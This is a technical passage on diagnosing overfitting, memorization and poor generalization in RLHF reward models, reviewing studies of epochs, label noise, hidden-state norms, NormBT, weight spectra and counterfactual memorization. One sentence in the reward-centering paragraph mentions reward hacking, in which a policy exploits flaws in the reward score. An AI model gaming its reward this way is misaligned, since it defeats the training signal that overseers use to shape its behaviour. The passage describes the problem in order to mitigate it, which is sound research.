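With language models, developers moved to training reward models in a single pass over the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its reward models tended to overfit after one epoch. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the team at first shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset. The models then updated on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted even within one epoch. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch removed this overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy and loss. Lambert adds that averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs keeps prompts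 with more responses from dominating.

The same paper describes a case of harmless overfitting. The team fine-tuned its language models on human-written demonstrations for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but further training improved both the reward model's score and human preference ratings. As with Guo and colleagues' image classifier, validation loss was a misleading measure of the quality that mattered.

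More recent recipes are less strict about training for a single epoch. *HelpSteer2* (2024) trained reward models of 70 and 340 billion parameters for two epochs on its own dataset, and the larger scored 92.0% on the first RewardBench. It trained comparison models on other datasets for one or two epochs, partly to even out differences in dataset size. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs, and saw no significant drop even after five. *RewardBench 2* reports from controlled experiments that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice.

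These findings conflict less than they seem. The recipes that allow repeated epochs rely on accuracy, which does not change when scores only grow in magnitude. Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting after one or two epochs, but they measured loss, and accuracy barely moved on their summarization data. The number of epochs is also a poor measure of exposure. The number of updates on the same response, the learning rate, and the label noise probably matter more. One epoch is a sensible default for a large, noisy dataset with plenty of new pairs. For a small, carefully labelled dataset, a second or third epoch is worth trying, provided someone monitors both loss and accuracy.

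### Inflated scores and noisy labels

Few papers publish training curves for their reward models, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do so in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, for a model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and held out a tenth of the data. In the first epoch, accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together. After that, training accuracy kept rising, while validation accuracy stopped improving and declined somewhat.

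The scores jumped near the ends of epochs, at around 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Scores for chosen and rejected responses rose together, so the average gap between them barely changed even though training loss fell. Wang and colleagues call this reward inflation. Because the loss depends only on margins, a rise common to both scores can't have lowered it. The individual margins must have changed in a way that doesn't show in the average. For example, two pairs with margins of 3 and −1 have the same mean margin as two pairs with margins of 1, but their mean loss is 0.68 instead of 0.31.

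Their histograms of predicted probabilities are more informative. By about 10,000 steps, most probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1 on both training and validation pairs. A probability near 0 for the chosen response in a validation pair is a confident mistake. Logging the highest and lowest percentiles of the margin would show this, whereas the mean can hide it entirely.

Part of what the model learned after the first epoch was noise. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average still scored the rejected response above the preferred one after training on that label. GPT-4's judgements were consistent with these margins, matching the original label for only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average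 margins, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest.

Validation labels come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kind of noise, so a model can gain held-out accuracy by reproducing labelling errors. Wang and colleagues used three validation sets: the original one, a version relabelled by GPT-4, and the pairs on which both labels agreed. On the original set, the ordinary reward model did better than models trained with corrected or softened labels, but its accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated widely. The models trained with corrected or softened labels were stable on all three. When the team used them for reinforcement learning without the KL penalty, the policy drifted from its starting point at a constant rate instead of suddenly accelerating. GPT-4's labels are imperfect and the results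 cover only one model size, but the steadier policy training is evidence that doesn't depend on those labels.

When the team trained only on the easiest pairs, the tenth of the data with the largest average margins, training loss quickly fell almost to zero while validation loss rose. They attribute this to surface patterns in those pairs. A near-zero training loss therefore doesn't show that a reward model is good.

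Annotator disagreement also limits held-out accuracy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the labelers are interchangeable, a perfect model that always predicts the majority's choice would match a single labeler on between 73% and 84% of pairs. The figure is 73% if all the disagreement comes from pairs where labelers are equally likely to choose either response, and 84% if it is spread evenly across all pairs. Training accuracy far above this range means that the model has memorized individual labels, and held-out accuracy above it suggests data leakage.

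### Does higher accuracy give a better policy?

Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not predict how robust reward models were under optimization. Accuracy isn't a safe substitute either. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to questions. They saved versions at different points in training, with test accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness, and trained small T5 language models against them. In each task, the best language model came from training against a reward model with moderate accuracy.

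Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. They can't mean that the reward model itself overfits in the usual sense, because they measured accuracy on test data, where overfitting lowers it. The "paradox" could instead be an effect of the scale of the scores. They varied accuracy by varying the number of training steps, and longer training usually also makes scores larger, which puts stronger optimization pressure on the policy. They could have tested this by rescaling every version to the same spread of scores before training the policies.

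A further weakness is that three other learned reward models, rather than humans, rated the final answers. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, nearly the same as those of the best reward models under test. The errors of such judges may be larger than the differences between good policies. Searching for the best result also favours the middle of the accuracy range, because it contains more reward-model versions than the top. The experiments cover only one dataset of 3,853 training questions, one reward-model architecture and one family of small policies, limits that Chen and colleagues mostly acknowledge.

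The benchmark results discussed earlier make it plausible that the most accurate checkpoint doesn't necessarily train the best policy. The paradox experiments add little support for going further and deliberately choosing a less accurate reward model.

### When prompts or responses change

The drop in accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar text depends on which part of the input is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model on pairs of summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarize. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

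| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the prompts did. Translating only the prompts lowered both accuracy and calibration error, so a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a better model.

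For finer control, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with increasing probability. Slight damage to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on clean text. Good calibration on near-gibberish has little value, because it only means that the model's low confidence matches its low accuracy. Mildly unfamiliar responses are the dangerous ones, and a policy produces them during training as it drifts away from the responses the annotators saw.

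Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This is troubling in summarization, because nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without the source text. The reward model must have been scoring the summaries largely without using the source. LeVine and colleagues tested only one reward model. They also warn that random word changes don't represent any real distribution shift, and that the original preference may no longer hold when the text is badly damaged.

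They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, using the energy $-\log(e^{s_0}+e^{s_1})$ of the two responses' scores. This ranked a pair with translated responses as more unusual than an English pair 73% of the time, and a pair with translated prompts 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The method is probably weakened by its dependence on the level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary.

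### What a leaky split hides

All of these readings are reliable only if the held-out pairs are new to the model, and splitting the data by pair often fails to ensure this. If a labeler ranks nine responses to one prompt and the developer holds out a random tenth of the 36 pairs, each response in a held-out pair still appears in about six training pairs. Counting each response's wins in the training data would then be enough to order most of the held-out pairs correctly, without using the text of the responses. A reward model that memorizes responses benefits in the same way, so its validation curve follows its training curve without the gap that would normally reveal overfitting.

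The remedy is to keep everything from one prompt, and from near-copies of it, on the same side of the split. Each user's prompts also need to stay together, because users tend to ask similar things repeatedly. The InstructGPT team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, accepted at most 200 prompts per user, and assigned each user's prompts to only one of the training, validation and test sets.

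Annotators can be a source of leakage too, because a model can learn particular people's habits. To measure this, the team divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% on those of the held-out group. So nearly 3 points of the higher figure came from training on the same labelers' preferences. The loss is modest, and the team took it as evidence that its models generalize.

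The source of the responses is the easiest thing to overlook when holding out data. If one language model wrote all the responses, a split by prompt still tests the reward model only on that language model's style. Hong, Lee and colleagues therefore use four held-out splits to distinguish the effects of unfamiliar prompts from those of unfamiliar response sources. *RewardBench 2* uses responses from 20 models and some written by humans, and takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased user conversations.

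Its developers also checked for overlap with twenty evaluations commonly used to test finished language models. Most earlier reward model benchmarks took their prompts from such evaluations. A benchmark that shares prompts with the evaluation it is meant to predict may correlate with it for that reason alone, even if the reward model never trained on either.

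## Norms, gradients and spectra measured inside the network

Held-out pairs can show that a reward model's scores have grown or that its ranking has got worse, but not where in the network the change happened. To find out, it helps to split up the score. As the dot product of the head vector $w$ and the hidden state $h$, it has three factors:

$$s = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

Double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The margin splits the same way, with the difference between the two hidden states in place of $h$:

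$$m = \|w\|\,\|h_c-h_r\|\cos\psi_\Delta$$

Suppose the head has length 1, the two hidden states are 10 apart, and the cosine between the head and their difference is 0.1, which gives a margin of 1. The margin rises to 4 if the distance grows to 40 or the cosine rises to 0.4, and the loss falls by the same amount either way. A larger distance at the same angle only magnifies the existing difference, while a larger cosine means that a larger share of the difference counts toward the score.

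### The head stays put while the distances grow

Hong and colleagues tracked these factors in an experiment on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the gold scorer and provided all the labels. The training set had 51,200 prompts with one pair of responses each.

The four held-out sets differ in whether the prompts, and the models that answered them, appeared in the training data. One set contains the two remaining responses to each training prompt, and another contains new prompts answered by the same 17 models. For the other two sets, four models outside this group answered the training prompts in one and the new prompts in the other.

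Hong and colleagues found that the distances between hidden states grew and spread, while the head kept its length of about 1. They attribute this to the head's gradient, which is small early on because the hidden states lie close together and later because the margins are wide. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. With 128 pairs per update, one epoch has only 400 updates, and for the 3-billion-parameter models the rate peaked at 0.000003 and then declined to zero. If the optimizer was Adam, whose steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, each weight could move by about 0.0006 in total. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a typical head weight starts at about 0.022, so the head's length could change by about 3% at most, whatever the gradients were. A higher learning rate might well make the head grow too.

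### A penalty on the average score

To limit the spread, Hong and colleagues add a penalty that they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(s_{c,i}+s_{r,i}\bigr)\right)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $\lambda$ was 0.001 in the main experiment. The table gives the share of pairs that the 3-billion-parameter models ranked the same way as ArmoRM. For three of the sets, Hong and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, the accuracy is therefore (1 + τ)/2.

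| Prompts | Response models | Llama, plain | Llama, penalty | Qwen, plain | Qwen, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New | Familiar | 84.0% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Familiar | New | 81.0% | 82.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| New | New | 80.5% | 81.5% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

The plain models did almost as well on new prompts, but lost about 3 to 6 percentage points on responses from new models. Part of that drop may come from harder comparisons. The original 17 response models range from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, whereas the four new ones are all small instruction-tuned models, whose answers are probably closer in quality. The penalty improved results by at most about a point, and by less than 0.1 points on every set for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

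The benefit looked larger once a policy trained on the scores. ArmoRM's score for the policy stalled in the second half of training with the plain Qwen scorer but kept rising with the penalized one. Hong and colleagues also trained a penalized 8-billion-parameter scorer on a curated dataset and compared it with a published plain scorer trained on the same data. The policy trained against the penalized scorer won 9.02% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, while the policy trained against the plain one won 8.41%. The first policy's responses were also 39% shorter, although the win rates already adjust for length.

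On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, while overall accuracy stayed at 70%. This trade-off could still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs better predicts how well the resulting policy performs.

TRL, an open-source library for training language models, offers a similar option called reward centering. It adds a loss term that pulls the average score toward zero, with a recommended strength of 0.01. According to the documentation, centering is useful because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the level of the scores undetermined, and because it helps with reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the score. Centering makes scores easier to compare between runs. But adding a constant to the scores of all responses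 to a prompt doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, so any protection against reward hacking must come from side effects on the hidden states.

### Does dispersion cause the errors?

Hong and colleagues call the dispersion of hidden-state norms the main source of poor generalization. Their evidence shows that the two occur together, but the case for causation has several gaps.

The penalty's formula does not match the paper's justification for it. The paper describes a gradient for each response that is proportional to that response's own score, but differentiating the formula gives every response the same gradient, proportional to the batch average. A batch with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 has a penalty of zero, as does one with scores of 30, 10, −10 and −30. A penalty on the average squared score would produce the gradient described, and would rise from 5 to 500 between these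 batches. Either the code differs from the formula or the penalty reduces dispersion indirectly, in which case it may also improve generalization by some other route.

Their comparisons with other losses gave mixed results. A loss that also pushes every chosen score up and every rejected score down, which they expected to increase dispersion, gave worse rankings than the plain loss throughout. On responses from new models, a hinge loss helped the two Llama models slightly and hurt the two Qwen models. It should have helped if growth was the problem, because it stops rewarding a margin once the margin reaches a fixed size.

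The most awkward result for their explanation comes from logit normalization, a method that Wei and colleagues proposed for overconfident classifiers in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022). A classifier's logits are its raw outputs, one per class, and the method divides them by their joint length so that the loss no longer favours larger outputs. Hong and colleagues adapted it to pairs:

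$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_c-s_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2+s_r^2}}\right)$$

Multiplying both scores by 10 leaves this loss unchanged, which removes the incentive for growth, but the loss gave worse results than the plain loss on every held-out set. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information and should be restrained only mildly. The fraction also can't exceed √2, which caps the predicted probability at 80%, and it changes when the same arbitrary constant is added to both scores. Adding 10 to scores of 1 and 0, for example, lowers the fraction from 1 to about 0.07.

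The hypothesis concerns variation in the lengths of hidden states, but the growth curves show the distance between two hidden states, which can be large even when their lengths are equal. For example, two vectors of length 10 at right angles are about 14 apart. A more direct test would be to rescale a trained model's hidden states to a common length and check whether the model then ranks unfamiliar responses better.

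Hong and colleagues also compared the effective rank of the hidden states, which estimates how many directions they spread over. It is $\exp(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j)$, where $p_j$ is each singular value's share of the total, so four equal singular values give 4 and a single dominant one gives nearly 1. The plain 8-billion-parameter scorer had an effective rank of 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the penalized one had 33.5 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues interpret the gap in the plain model as overfitting. The measure is attractive for monitoring because it needs no preference labels, but the comparison covers only two models, and the two datasets differ in content.

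### Distant pairs dominate the updates

The distance between hidden states also determines how strongly a pair influences training. The loss changes with the margin at the rate $-\sigma(-m)$, and the margin changes with the head at the rate $h_c-h_r$. By the chain rule, the head's gradient has length

$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right\| = \sigma(-m)\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

At a margin of 0, a pair with distance 1 gives a gradient of 0.5 and a pair with distance 10 gives 5, although the model's predicted preference is 50% for both. A correctly ranked pair can also have a larger gradient than a misranked one. If the head has length 1, the margin of a pair at distance 1 can't fall below −1, so its gradient can't exceed 0.73. A pair at distance 10 that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 has a gradient of 1.19.

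In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to the rest of the network. There the distance gives only an upper limit on the gradient, under a smoothness assumption, so they measured the relationship. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance correlated across pairs at 0.93 with the sensitivity of the margin to all the weights. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at first and 0.93 after some training. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Many of these pairs are two nearly identical programs, one with a bug.

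The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu/\|h_c-h_r\|$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance $\|h_c-h_r\|$ over recent batches. NormBT treats this weight as a constant when computing gradients, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the weight. If the running average is 4, pairs with distances 1 and 10 get weights of 4 and 0.4, and at a margin of 0 both give a gradient of norm 2.

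The table shows RewardBench accuracy for both base models on two training sets of 80,000 pairs.

| Base model and training data | Average, plain | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

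Accuracy rose more on reasoning pairs than on any other category in all four settings, as expected from the gradient argument. It also rose by 2.5 points on chat pairs for Gemma on Skywork and on safety pairs for Llama on Unified-Feedback. With five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, the reasoning gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and the other categories changed by about half a point or less. NormBT also selected better responses in best-of-n sampling with up to 402 candidates, as scored by a larger reward model used as the gold standard.

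Without the running average, accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below its level with the plain loss, so the overall scale of the weights matters a great deal. Capping the size of the total gradient at 5 raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain in that setting. All runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so it is unclear how much the method helps with Adam. Two responses can also have similar hidden states because neither is really better, in which case NormBT amplifies what is mostly label noise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it was small in their curated datasets, from which they had removed pairs with equal ratings. They did not test the scorer in reinforcement learning.

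NormBT doesn't stop the distances from growing. It only keeps the uneven distances from deciding which pairs the model learns most from.

### Keeping the hidden states useful for text

Hidden states can also go wrong without any change in length, by losing information that the language model acquired in pretraining. A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can distort the features underneath. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, address this by keeping the original text-generating head alongside the reward head. Both use the same hidden states, and the total loss is

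$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{text}}$$

In the simplest version, the text loss trains the model to assign high probability to the chosen response. The hidden states must then stay useful for generating text while they adapt to scoring it.

With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this version raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source from 68.8% to 71.5%. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with unfamiliar prompts and responses, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. With ten times as much data, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on the held-out pairs and 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. In both cases, testing only on the held-out pairs would have shown only a small part of the improvement.

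Freezing the language model and training only a new head did worst, with 63.9% accuracy on familiar pairs and 68.6% on HHH-Alignment. The hidden states therefore have to change for the model to learn preferences, so movement away from their starting point is not a fault in itself. The text loss could also be used for monitoring, although Yang and colleagues did not propose this. If it rises on ordinary text while preference accuracy stays flat, the model is probably losing general features without getting better at predicting preferences.

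### Growth in the weights themselves

The total norm of all the weights is easier to log than any of these quantities, but it also grows in ordinary training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured it in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers. At that rate, it grows tenfold between steps 1,000 and 100,000, far more than the weight norm of a linear model on separable data, which grows logarithmically.

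The direction of the weights changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next, which Merrill and colleagues take as a sign that the direction converges. That evidence is weak on its own, because steps of a fixed size turn the weight vector less as it grows, even if its direction never settles. Random steps of equal size would also make the norm grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

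Merrill and colleagues tested the effect of weight growth by multiplying all the weights of several trained models by 1,000 and comparing the activations before and after. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. These networks already behave much as they would with infinitely large weights, where smooth functions become steps and attention either picks out the best-matching positions or averages over many. Merrill and colleagues regard this as a normal bias of training that may even help, so a growing weight norm is not evidence of overfitting.

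### Power laws in a layer's eigenvalues

Martin and Mahoney proposed a diagnostic that needs no data at all, only the weights. Their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, takes each layer's weight matrix $W$ and computes the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squares of the matrix's singular values. In a randomly initialized layer, the eigenvalues follow a known distribution with a sharp upper edge. In trained layers, a tail of much larger eigenvalues appears, and the tool fits a power law to it:

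$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} < \lambda < \lambda_{\max}$$

A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. When the upper limit is far away, the standard estimate from $n$ eigenvalues above the cutoff is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

For a toy tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with a cutoff of 1, this gives an exponent of 1.96. For the narrower tail 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, it gives 4.1. Moving the cutoff from 1 to 2 in the first example raises the exponent to 2.44. The choice of cutoff still matters in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues.

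That would change the diagnosis, because an exponent below 2 is the proposed sign of overfitting. Sources differ on the upper end of the healthy range. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts it at 4 and labels layers above that undertrained. *SETOL* (2025) gives 2 to 6 as the usual range, and *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) also uses 6 as the threshold for "undertrained".

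The lower limit of 2 is prone to false alarms. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits to nearly 10,000 layers from more than 50 pretrained architectures. Between 70% and 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4, but 10% to 20% were below 2. The limit would count all of those layers as overfitted, even though they come from widely used models, so a single low exponent is weak evidence of overfitting.

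The best support for the threshold comes from small networks. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studied networks that learn to generalize and then lose that ability after much more training. It found exponents below 2 in the overfitted state. It also notes that fits become unreliable when the whole spectrum is very heavy-tailed, which is the condition the diagnostic is supposed to detect.

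Tests on larger models are less encouraging. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared standard transformers with a variant that replaces layer normalization, a routine rescaling of activations, with a function that bounds them. In one comparison, 92.2% of the variant's layers had an exponent below 6, against 63.6% of the standard model's, yet the variant's validation loss was 27.9% higher. This contradicts the idea that more "healthy" layers make a better model, though it doesn't test the threshold of 2. The power law itself is also partly an assumption. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared it with other distributions on attention matrices, found that it fit some of them significantly better than an exponential, and relied on earlier work to justify using it in general.

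No published work seems to have tested these exponents on reward models, and such a test would probably reveal little. The reward head is a single vector with a single eigenvalue, so it has no spectrum to fit. A reward model inherits its other layers from a language model, and a short run at a low learning rate barely changes them, so their exponents mostly reflect the pretraining. Multiplying a layer by any constant also leaves its exponent unchanged, so the method cannot detect uniform growth. At most, a developer could compare each layer's exponent with its value before reward training and investigate large changes.

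### What to log

TRL's reward trainer logs the loss, the accuracy, the average margin and the mean, minimum and maximum score. It doesn't log the norm of the reward head's weights or of the hidden states. The logged minimum and maximum are averages over the logging interval, which can hide a brief spike. The quantities below take little extra computation because the forward pass already produces the hidden states.

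| Quantity | What a change can indicate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the head | Growth in the final layer | Growth in the hidden states |
| Lengths of hidden states, average and highest percentiles | Outliers and dispersion | Changes in direction |
| Distance between the hidden states of a pair, same statistics | Magnified differences | Whether the difference affects the score |
| Cosine between the head and that difference | Differences turning toward or away from the head | Changes in scale |
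| Share of the head's gradient from the most distant tenth of pairs | A few pairs dominating the updates | Whether those pairs deserve it |

Measuring the same sample of pairs each time keeps the results comparable. The sample should include training pairs, held-out pairs and responses from models that did not contribute to the training data. If the distances grow on all of them while the cosine and the held-out accuracy stay flat, the model is mostly magnifying differences it already represented. If the distances or lengths grow mainly on the unfamiliar responses, there is less reason to trust scores for a policy's new outputs.

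The total weight norm may not show any of this. In the 400-update run described above, each weight could move by about 0.0006, which is 3% of a typical weight if that weight has a size of 0.02. When the changes are perpendicular to the existing weight vector, as small changes in billions of dimensions nearly are, the total norm rises by only 0.045%. The same changes can still add up across layers to a large shift in the hidden states. The total norm can also rise without affecting the scores, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant has no effect if the network normalizes that layer's output.

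## Which training examples the model memorizes

Identifying which training pairs a reward model has memorized requires comparing models that trained on a given pair with models that did not. A gap between training and held-out accuracy shows only that the model has memorized some of its data, and averages of norms or gradients over many pairs do not identify the memorized pairs either.

### One pair, in and out of the training set

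Counterfactual memorization is the result of that comparison, averaged over many training runs on different subsets of the data:

$$\mathrm{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[p_i \mid i \text{ in training}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_i \mid i \text{ held out}\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose in pair $i$. Suppose it averages 0.95 in runs that include the pair and 0.55 in runs that leave it out. The pair's counterfactual memorization is then 0.40, and most of the model's confidence above chance comes from training on that pair. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the difference is only 0.02, because training on the other pairs gives almost the same probability. The two cases can't be distinguished by looking only at a model trained on the pair, since $p_i$ averages 0.95 in both.

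The measure uses probabilities, so it also increases when score margins grow. A pair with a margin of 1 when held out and 4 after training goes from 0.73 to 0.98, which counts as 0.25 of memorization even though the model ranks it correctly both times. A high value can come from a wrong label or from a correct label on an unusual pair. A misclick might average 0.9 when the pair is in the training set and 0.2 when it is held out, but so might a correct label on a pair where a one-word answer beats an essay.

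### Fifty reward models on two datasets

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on each of two public datasets, PRISM (57,900 preference pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs). In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated responses from 1 to 100. The responses to each opening prompt came from a pool of 21 language models, and the winning model wrote all the later responses. In COMMUNITY, about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States picked the best of four responses, all written by the same Llama model.

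Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 training sets. Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users at a time, so that a model could not learn someone's taste from that person's other pairs. They trained for three epochs in order to study memorization, although held-out accuracy was best after one. By the end of training, it had dropped from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The results therefore describe overtrained models better than models trained for the usual single epoch.

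Most pairs had high probabilities whether or not the model had trained on them, and strongly memorized pairs were rare. To find out what they had in common, the team annotated every response with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and compliance with the request, and added the datasets' own information about users and response models. The team then trained a small neural network to predict the three quantities in the formula (training probability, held-out probability and memorization) from each pair's features. On test pairs, it explained 56%, 52% and 39% of their variance, respectively, for PRISM, and 63%, 38% and 33% for COMMUNITY. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, because each held-out average comes from only five runs.

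The table shows how much several groups of features contributed to these predictions. The first three columns of numbers give the average size of a group's Shapley values, which divide each prediction among its input features. The last column gives the share of the variance in memorization that the group explains by itself.

| Dataset and feature group | Training probability | Held-out probability | Memorization | Variance explained alone |
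|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| PRISM, gap between the two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 21% |
| PRISM, length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1% |
| COMMUNITY, estimated rating gap | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 24% |
| COMMUNITY, traits of the user | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 19% |
| COMMUNITY, length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0% |

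### Easy pairs, dataset markers and crude rules

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize the wrong pairs. In PRISM, the probability for training pairs rose steadily with the gap between the two ratings, while the probability for held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. They argue that an ideal reward model would generalize to obvious cases and memorize only the close or controversial ones.

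This is the least secure of their three findings. For PRISM, the team included the rating gap in the training loss, following Llama 2, which had reported that this helps on clearly different responses and hurts on similar ones. The plain Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on the ratings, so the added term may have produced much of the effect. The rating gap alone also explained 30% of the variance in held-out probability, nearly as much as the 36% for training probability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it barely matters for unseen pairs.

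The COMMUNITY models were trained without the extra term, but the users gave no ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore estimated the gap from prompts that several users had answered. The best-fitting probability for a pair is then the share of users who agree on it, so a model given only the text can't fit disputed pairs as well as agreed ones, however much it memorizes. This explains the rise in training probability but not the smaller rise in held-out probability.

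The evidence that the models learned markers of how the dataset was built is more convincing for PRISM than for COMMUNITY. The PRISM reward models never received the names of the models that wrote the responses, but they could recognize those models' styles. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 response models in nearly the same order as the users' ratings did. When a user rejected a response from a generally popular model, the held-out probability dropped sharply, but the training probability dropped only moderately. The reward models had apparently learned which styles usually win and then memorized the exceptions. Still, the response model's identity by itself explained only 2% of the variance in memorization, so its top rank depends on how the Shapley values divide credit among related features.

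In COMMUNITY, held-out probabilities were lowest for users with at most a secondary education, most of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference in these users' English or choice of topics and concluded that the models had memorized the recruitment wave. But the probabilities could also be low because these users' preferences were less consistent or differed from the majority's, since the group made up only about a seventh of the users.

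Third, the models learned rules that are roughly right, such as preferring longer or more compliant answers, but applied them too widely. In both datasets, length and complexity affected held-out probabilities about twice as much as training probabilities. The models relied on these rules for pairs they had not seen, but had memorized the exceptions among the training pairs. They also generalized well to pairs where the user preferred compliance, but had to memorize those where the user preferred a refusal. A separate analysis extracted features from the hidden states without a prepared list of features. It found that the most memorized pairs in PRISM tended to have very short chosen responses, some of them a single word, but found few clear differences in COMMUNITY.

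These results are all associations, and they come from small models. Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added parameters, here 2% of the total. Earlier studies they cite found that methods like LoRA memorize less than full fine-tuning at equal performance, so a fully fine-tuned reward model might memorize more. In a smaller experiment on PRISM, a 3-billion-parameter model memorized slightly more, but its memorization estimates correlated strongly with those from the 1B model and ranked the feature groups in nearly the same order. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

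### Cheaper signals from a single run

Few developers have the compute to train a reward model 25 times. Several methods that need less compute record the model's behavior on each pair during one run and use that record to identify pairs that are likely to be unusual.

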